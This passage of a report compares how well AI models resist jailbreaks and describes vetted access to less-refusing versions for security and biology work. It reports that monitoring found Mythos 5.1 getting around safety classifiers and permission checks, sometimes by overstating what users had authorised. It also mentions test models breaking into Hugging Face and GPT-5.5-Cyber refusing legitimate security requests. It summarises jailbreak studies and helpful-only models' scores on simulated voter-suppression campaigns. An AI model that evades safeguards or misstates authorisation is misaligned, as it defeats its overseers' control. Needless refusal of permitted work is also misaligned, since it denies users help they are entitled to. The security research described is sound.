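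Cisco's figures also cover much milder harms than FAR.AI's. In the 2026 study, single requests for hate speech, profanity or specialised advice succeeded most often. A company may reasonably put less effort into preventing a rude answer than into preventing help with a nerve agent, so a model could do poorly on Cisco's test and well on FAR.AI's.

### Chinese open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also evaluates Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 it worked with the British institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured how well Kimi K3 could attack software and found that it trailed the leading American hosted models. The assessment didn't measure jailbreak resistance, and K3 helped with hacking without refusing, so there was little need for a jailbreak.

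FAR.AI has tested the safeguards of two other Chinese models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every field. The easiest took an attacker about 15 minutes, because someone had posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and it still worked without changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

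Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, gave similar results. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used the same short attack with every request. Moonshot's effort to limit the model's hacking skills reduced what it could do, but evidently didn't make its refusals robust.

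Both models would look extremely safe in a test that used only direct requests. Their developers had trained them to recognise and decline harmful requests, but not to keep declining under attack. The results are also narrower in scope than the leaderboard's, because FAR.AI chose a few attacks that worked on these models, whereas for the leaderboard it ran the same 1,500 attacks against each company's model. Readers therefore can't use the two sets of figures to work out how many times weaker Kimi K3.1 Pro is than Grok 4.5.

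F5 Labs reported in July 2026 that some open-weight models were closing the security gap with hosted models, while others had nearly frontier-level ability but no guardrails.

### Attempts to break Fable 5 before release

Anthropic arranged several kinds of tests before it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Participants in its bug bounty, which rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside testing organisations also failed to find one for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing. Given the institute's record, a longer test might well have succeeded.

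Another outside partner tested Fable 5 with single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. The partner rated its safeguards against harmful hacking requests the strongest of any model it had tested. This is good evidence that Fable 5 resists casual attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists persistent ones, since Cisco's results show that single requests poorly predict what happens in a conversation.

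Anthropic tested its models against an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again or go back whenever the model blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some were no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks when it published the results.

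Most of these results come from Anthropic's own account of its product, though other organisations' findings support them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic revised them in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. It says it aims to make the remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop attackers before they use them widely.

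### Why counting jailbreaks misleads

A count of jailbreaks depends heavily on how many attacks the tester tries. FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in a set of 500, and would presumably have found thousands in a set of 5,000. The expert built the 385 largely from a small number of effective techniques, so blocking one technique might disable many of the jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they make possible. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the current proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

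- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what other available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs many retries.
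- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. One that is already online scores high.

A jailbreak technique that Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5 in 2026 would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Fable 5 also once wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The technique was also narrow, unlocking only routine defensive work. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks it in more than 99% of cases.

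The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score high on at least three criteria because it worked in every field that Struppek and colleagues tested, needed no adjustment and was already on social media. DeepSeek could block it on its own service but can't change downloaded copies. A simple count of jailbreaks would give it the same weight as any other.

The scale's capability score depends on what else is available, so it can change while the jailbreak and the model stay the same. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. A jailbreak that unlocked those skills in Fable 5 would have scored high in June, before any comparable open-weight model existed, and would score lower now,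 even though Fable 5's safeguards would be no stronger. Companies also benefit from low scores for their own products, and the draft doesn't yet specify who would check the scores.

### Open weights, spending and timing

Open-weight models do worst in these tests and hosted models do best, but they differ in more than whether their weights are open. FAR.AI tests Fable 5 together with the classifiers around it, which a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't have. This fairly compares what attackers face in practice, but it can't show whether Moonshot's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's. That would require running the same attacks on Fable 5's underlying model without the classifiers.

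Open weights can't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure in a test by Struppek and colleagues, who attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could have used filters there like those of any other hosted model, but a jailbreak that was already public got past whatever protection the model had.

The effort a company puts into security seems to explain much of the difference in jailbreak resistance. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They add that companies have publicly described the main methods, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that run on its internal calculations. Google and xAI could use all of these on their hosted models. The weak results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 therefore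 suggest that thorough defences matter at least as much as keeping the weights private.

Cisco's 2025 results suggest that open-weight developers also differ from one another. Attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeeded 39.66% of the time in conversation, the second-lowest rate, and 6.35% of the time on single requests, which tied for the lowest. Attacks on Meta's Llama 3.3, whose developer expects customers to add their own protections, succeeded 87.02% of the time in conversation. Both models are open-weight and Cisco tested them the same way, so their developers' choices probably account for much of the gap. None of these comparisons includes an open-weight model with defences as extensive as those around Fable 5.

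Differences in when the tests were done also make comparisons harder. AISI's 7-hour figure is for a model from 2025. The open-weight models Cisco tested are from 2025 or earlier, while the hosted ones include some from 2026. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summer of 2026, and Google has since released Gemini 4. A difference between one company's old result and another's new one may reflect only improvements in safeguards over time.

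Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids part of this problem by running the same tests on new models as they appear. By early December 2026 it covered 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and gave the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would succeed. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 25% chance of at least one success against Astra and about 69% against Neon, unless the company closed the account first.

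## Do companies and governments have versions that refuse less?

Anthropic and OpenAI both openly supply approved customers with versions of their models that refuse less than the public ones. The evidence is best for security work, where both companies have published test results. For government versions and internal models, the evidence is mostly short statements in company documents, with few figures.

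### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of its most capable class, only to a small group of organisations that defend networks or provide critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to release a model this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It did so less than three months later, releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported.

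Fable and Mythos are the clearest case of a privileged version because they are one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which covers the company's tests before release, reports that the two have identical weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November version the same way. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of that version's system card, identifies more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, as the only difference. All these accounts rely on information from Anthropic, but the company would gain little by inventing a difference that annoys many of its customers.

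Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning the use of one model's answers to train a competing model. The fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes Mythos 5 as lacking these classifiers. The launch announcement is more precise about which classifiers are lifted for each group of users.

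In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. In those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos, so most of the public would gain nothing from the restricted version. But the figure is an average over all customers, most of whom have no reason to ask about exploits or viruses. It also counts sessions, not requests, and doesn't show how the fallbacks were spread among users, so a security analyst could run into one every day.

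Anthropic also tested Fable 5 on a set of offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers on. When a classifier blocked Fable, the attempt ended instead of passing to Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on the tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, so the test shows how much the classifiers cover but not how well they withstand an attack.

In ordinary use, Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces, so the customer still gets some help. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. For security work, the gap between public and restricted access is roughly the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos.

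One of Anthropic's tests suggests how large that gap may be. The company gave its models 50 categories of crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn the crashes into working attacks, with five attempts per category. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines malicious code.

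### Safeguards lifted one field at a time

At the June launch, Anthropic gave its security partners Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For biologists, it planned a version that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones, so a vaccine researcher would get no more help with an exploit than a member of the public. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a life sciences programme or a cybersecurity programme.

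The restrictions on the public version were broadest in biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 at first routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company said it made the change because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might use its models for highly risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

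Anthropic's example is a type of virus that delivers gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, but they did so better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A gene therapy researcher and an attacker might therefore send very similar requests, and Fable 5 would pass both to the weaker model.

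The public version has since moved somewhat closer to the restricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic expected safeguards to intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer interventions per session in cybersecurity.

Part of the change in cybersecurity came from a new policy. Anthropic now lets everyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but still blocks looking for flaws in compiled programs, which are what computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule will sometimes also block defenders, such as a hospital checking a program it bought from a supplier.

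Some customers can also benefit from Mythos indirectly. Claude Security, which is open to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers don't send the model their own requests, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

### What Mythos still refuses

Mythos 5.1 has no outside filters, but it has the same refusal training as Fable, and in Anthropic's own tests it refuses most plainly malicious requests. In one passage of the system card, Anthropic describes it as having no safeguards, which is true only of the filters.

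In one test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for secretly monitoring someone, and 61 sensitive requests that its policy permits, such as testing a website for weaknesses, through Claude Code, its programming tool. It ran each request ten times, without the additional safeguards it may apply in the released product.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
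|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

The two Mythos models refused malicious requests about as often as Sonnet 5, a public model, and more often than Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have trained its restricted version to refuse less than its public models. The extra freedom comes from removing classifiers, which helps most when the model itself would have answered the request.

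Outside security and biology, Mythos behaves much like other Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on requests related to its general usage policy. For version 5.1, Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The underlying model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5. Most of the shortfall against recent models came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use.

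The same test showed a difference in refusals that has nothing to do with vetting. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses in its own app, the share of harmful responses fell from about 5.3% to 0.47%, with no change to the model. Developers who use the programming interface don't get those instructions automatically, so they start with a model that is slightly more permissive on subjects such as drugs, without having to prove who they are. Anthropic measured both figures without its real-time filters, so the gap between the finished products may be smaller.

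Anthropic also monitors Mythos users. In June, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for misuse and new jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's Cyber models

OpenAI trains separate models for security work because its public models themselves refuse much of it. Removing the outside filters from GPT-5.6 Sol barely raised the share of advanced security requests it completed.

| Model | Announced | What OpenAI changed | Advanced requests completed |
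|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | Trained to refuse less, with added skill at analysing compiled programs | No figure published |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Trained mainly to be more permissive | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Trained to refuse less and to find and exploit flaws better | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | By late November 2026 | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for each organisation | No figure published |

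OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the first of these models as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. OpenAI first offered it to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It presented the analysis of compiled programs as a special feature of this model, but a month later it listed the same kind of work among the uses of ordinary GPT-5.5 for approved defenders, so a task can move quickly from the most restricted level to a wider one.

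OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares answers at three levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system either flagged the conversation or offered safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and explained how to fix the flaw.

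The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested checks that wouldn't exploit anything. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for the attack and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI chose these examples to highlight the differences, so they show what each level can permit but not how often it does.

OpenAI didn't intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Security researchers complained that it kept refusing requests. OpenAI responded in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber and published the completion rates in the table. The test included requests for help bypassing a login and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

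In one of the August examples, someone asked for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. The new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. In May, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would continue to block malicious activities, including credential theft, for approved defenders. The August answer comes close to helping with credential theft, although people a company hires to break into its own machines also need such tools.

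The rise from 57.3% to 95.0% is good evidence that OpenAI made the model refuse much less, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of requests. The test measures how often a model responds, not how often it responds correctly. The 1.5% for the public version of Sol is not its completion rate for security work in general, because the test contains only advanced requests of the kind OpenAI wants the public model to decline.

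GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than Sol but doesn't outperform it on every test. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into attacks on one benchmark and at judging the severity of new flaws. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's access programme, also did best on a harder exploit test at its standard length. An approved team may therefore want the specialised model only for requests that Sol refuses.

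Anthropic can lift a classifier for one customer without changing how well the model works, whereas OpenAI has to train and test a separate model each time.

Axios reported that the August launch came days after OpenAI delayed Astra, its next model, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber was below that level, so it was willing to reduce that model's refusals for approved users while withholding the more capable Astra from everyone.

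OpenAI warns that Daybreak doesn't remove all safeguards or all refusals, and that some safeguards can apply even in Daybreak Red, the higher tier. Axios therefore overstated the access in June when it described approved researchers and government partners as having "unrestricted access" to OpenAI's security models.

### Government versions

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them, and only people who work in classified environments have access. Anthropic says the models "refuse less" when working with classified information.

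The statement probably refers to a fairly ordinary problem. A public model that is given a document marked secret can't tell whether the user is an intelligence analyst or someone with a leaked copy, so it may decline to summarise it. An analyst who works only with such documents would find that model useless. The other improvements Anthropic lists concern the model's skill rather than what it is allowed to do, such as better knowledge of languages that matter to national security and better interpretation of cybersecurity data.

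Anthropic has said publicly that Claude Gov refuses less, which is good evidence that a government has had such a version. It is hard to tell how different that version is, because Anthropic published no refusal rate or list of what the models still refuse, and outsiders can't test models that run only on classified networks. The company says the models went through the same safety testing as its others, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they help with attacks or weapons that the public models refuse to discuss.

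Refusals are also only one of the limits on how a government can use a model. For example, a model would sort the names in a surveillance file if it were given only a list of names, but a contract can forbid that use. The contract's terms may therefore be strict or loose whether or not the government version refuses less than the public one.

Governments, like companies, can get versions that refuse less. OpenAI has a separate application form for governments that want Daybreak. Anthropic launched Mythos 5, its restricted version, in collaboration with the US government and planned to consult the government about giving more partners access.

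### Helpful-only models

Evaluators need helpful-only models because a refusal hides what a model can do. If an ordinary model refuses to plan the production of a pathogen, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have helped, but someone who later gets past the refusal or steals the weights would find out.

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks, refusals made the model look less capable in several kinds of test, including those in which experts tried to plan an attack with its help. Anthropic therefore took some of the scores from an earlier helpful-only version.

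Anthropic tested whether its models could run influence campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, which banned accounts and limited posting as real platforms do. One task was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and another was to inflame divisions within a country. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first task and 28.5 on the second. The fully trained version refused to take part in either.

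The helpful-only scores fell within the range of Anthropic's upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the model's score was close to the maximum. If Anthropic had tested only the version it sells, it would not have found a concerning score.

Helpful-only models also serve as attackers in jailbreak tests. Anthropic used one as the automated attacker in its tests of Fable. A model with normal refusals might decline that role.

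Even these models sometimes refuse. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused, or did worse than it could, on "a small fraction" of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It had seen the same with Mythos 5. The company gives no rate. Any remaining refusals would make the model look safer than it is, but Anthropic doesn't think this behavior changed its conclusions.

Helpful-only models may differ from the finished product in more than their refusals. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 noticed overconfident plans, wrong orders of magnitude and guesses that the model presented as figures. Anthropic says these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so a person who obtained it might get worse advice than the finished product gives.

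Some outsiders use these models too. Anthropic's panels for chemical and biological testing included external specialists, and most participants used the helpful-only version, web search and research tools. Anthropic ran one exercise with a company called Frontier Design Group, in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Their research was defensive, but the model would also have helped them with many other tasks.

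### How companies use their own models

Companies also benefit when their employees use less restricted models for ordinary work. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates, which the company was still investigating in June. At that time, Fable 5, the public version, would have passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so a university laboratory without special access couldn't have used it to do the same work.

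OpenAI staff similarly used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and reported them to Google. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. The public benefits once the developers fix the flaws, but until then OpenAI knows about weaknesses in other people's software that few others could have found as easily.

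Internal models have some safeguards. Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models, and an AI system later reviews records of their work. With Mythos 5.1, this monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task. The cases show that at least some classifiers also operate inside the company.

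They also show that internal use carries risks besides an employee's bad intentions, as does the break-in at Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version it sells to security teams, was not involved.

### Attacks on the limits that remain

These differences are design choices. Anthropic decides which classifiers to turn off, and OpenAI decides which requests to train a model to answer. Neither choice determines how well the model's remaining refusals resist jailbreaks.

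Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests, but nobody had disguised the requests, so the result doesn't settle how well the model resists jailbreaks. Anthropic's longer tests, which used simulated conversations, give some reason for concern. Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave way after first refusing. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic exercise. It was also somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

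Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos and has the same weaknesses, but in cybersecurity and biology its classifiers can catch some of what the training misses. When Anthropic lifts those classifiers for a customer, only the training and the monitoring remain. Mythos should therefore be easier to jailbreak than Fable in the field where its safeguards are reduced. How much easier is unclear, because Anthropic ran its main tests of resistance to hacking requests on Fable. OpenAI included no jailbreak test in its announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber, but promised to publish a system card with further evaluations later.

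## Who can get refusals reduced, and on what terms?

In late 2026, an adult with a paid plan and a passport could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for fewer refusals in security work. Both companies reserved their widest access for organisations, and they dealt mainly with organisations in biology. The terms change often. Anthropic rewrote its security programme in October 2026 and planned to tighten one tier on 15 December.

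### OpenAI's Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security workers fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI also looks at who is asking. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with stronger checks for more powerful capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

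The scheme now belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as investigating a break-in or testing a repair. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing, in which testers, with the owner's permission, break into a system to find its weaknesses. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI applied the tiers to its main models as follows.

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
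|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
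| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Someone with only Blue must therefore choose between OpenAI's newest models, which refuse their requests as much as the public's, and an older model that refuses less.

The access rules for each tier change quickly. On 21 November, OpenAI reserved reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Red customers. Nine days later, Blue users could get them too if their organisation had Red approval. This helps colleagues of an approved testing team, but not individuals or organisations that have only Blue access. OpenAI said in late November that it was working to bring Astra's reduced refusals to Blue.

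Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that some may get Red as an exception, but they can't apply for it. Applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI said on 28 November that they also need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. The account must also use a security setting that turns off passwords and login codes sent by text or email. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't reset it.

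OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate route for organisations, with a business check through the verification service Persona followed by OpenAI's own review. Red requires separate approval and single sign-on, which lets an organisation control all its staff's logins in one place. By default, the programming interface for GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

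OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. It considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is about usefulness to others, so it probably favours people who protect widely used software over someone who looks after one small company.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

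Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had one level of access and didn't include Mythos. It now has three tiers, which Anthropic described as follows on 2 December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
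| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so the tier determines only how far the safeguards on these models loosen. An OpenAI tier also determines which models' safeguards loosen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the company's set of hacking scenarios, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6%. This suggests that an approved customer who uses the cheaper Opus 5.5 gives up some ability, but far from all of it.

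Applicants for Defense Access must say who they are and what they do, but they don't need certificates. An individual shows a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that staff log in with a second factor, such as a code from an app, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is the code that lets a customer's software send requests, so a stranger with a leaked key could get the customer's reduced refusals. From 15 December, Anthropic won't accept long-lived keys in this tier and will require login methods that a fake website can't capture.

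Red Team Access also requires the organisation to run background checks, use its own accounts and devices, and control what its network sends out. An in-house team must also prove that its employer has a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate for ISO 27001, a widely used security standard. The team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and supply certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

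Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic examines each application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". In its description of the tier, Anthropic doesn't name the agency involved or say whether that agency can veto an applicant. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

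Even in this tier, as in the other two, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference. A team approved to test a power grid, for example, may use Claude to look for ways to take control of it, but not to damage it.

Everyone in the programme must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos is still 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a system in which customers would store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, and automated monitoring would check it there.

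### A bug hunter, a testing firm and a hospital

Three applicants with legitimate work would get quite different results from these rules.

| Applicant | Anthropic, 2 December 2026 | OpenAI, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bug hunter | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.2 | Blue, with reduced refusals up to GPT-6 Sol |
| Five-person testing firm | Red Team Access, then a second approval for client work | Red for its own systems; client work probably needs the partner programme |
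| Hospital security team | Defense Access, or Red Team Access if it has its own testers | Blue, or Red if approved |

Bug hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in companies' software, can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access. Anthropic accepts their work as long as they do it independently and follow the rules of each reward scheme. On the Pro plan, Mythos is available only with extra usage credits. On the larger Max and Ultra plans, subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

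Individuals such as the bug hunter can almost certainly apply for access to Mythos 5.2, because the programme's detailed rules include individuals and set Mythos limits for the plans they use. Anthropic elsewhere describes the model as available to "vetted organizations", which would exclude them. Defense Access covers confirming that a flaw is real, but developing exploits falls under Red Team Access, so someone who needs a working attack to convince a software company may still be blocked.

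At OpenAI, the same bug hunter can apply only for Blue, so they can't get reduced refusals on its newest models, even with a long record of responsible discoveries. At Anthropic, they can apply to use the company's most capable model with reduced blocks.

The testing firm breaks into clients' systems for a living, so it needs Red Team Access from Anthropic. It can qualify with any one of four proofs in its own name:

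- a listing as an organisation that may assign official numbers to newly discovered flaws (a CVE Numbering Authority)
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams
- recent credit for discovering a flaw that received such a number
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST.

Credit for a discovery is probably the easiest for a small firm to obtain, since one is enough. A firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, however skilled its staff, and must publish information about its services. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, and two testers with certificates in offensive security, who would make up 40% of a staff of five.

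Red Team Access covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use Claude for clients, the firm must then register its testing as a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. The client can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic aims to decide on such services in about a week, so the firm would wait about three weeks in total if both reviews met their targets. If it started serving clients earlier, Anthropic could remove it from the programme.

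OpenAI's terms are harder to interpret. OpenAI designed Red partly for authorised testing, and lets customers work on any system they have explicit permission to test. But it also restricts Daybreak to an organisation's internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". Testing a client's network for a fee seems to fall under that exclusion, even with the client's written permission. OpenAI directs customers with externally facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. So a bank's in-house team could use Red for a test that the bank couldn't hire the five-person firm to run with it.

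The hospital has an easier time with both companies. Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of critical infrastructure, and the tier covers the work a hospital is most likely to need. Hospital staff who test its defences by attacking them can apply for Red Team Access, but if the hospital hires an outside firm for this, the firm has to apply. An Enterprise plan lets an administrator restrict the access to the security team, while a Team plan gives it to every user, including billing staff.

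If criminals have locked a hospital's files, even a two-day review could mean cancelled operations, and the hospital's team might have to use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did. A hospital would be wiser to apply before an attack and check that the access works.

Files from an infected server may also contain patient records. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the hospital would have to let Anthropic keep whatever it submits. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from data storage either, so the hospital would have to arrange one separately. The hospital could also remove the records before submitting the files, but that takes time and someone has to know where the records are.

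Cost may be less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites operators of critical infrastructure, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised access, but doesn't promise funding or approval.

### Access for biologists

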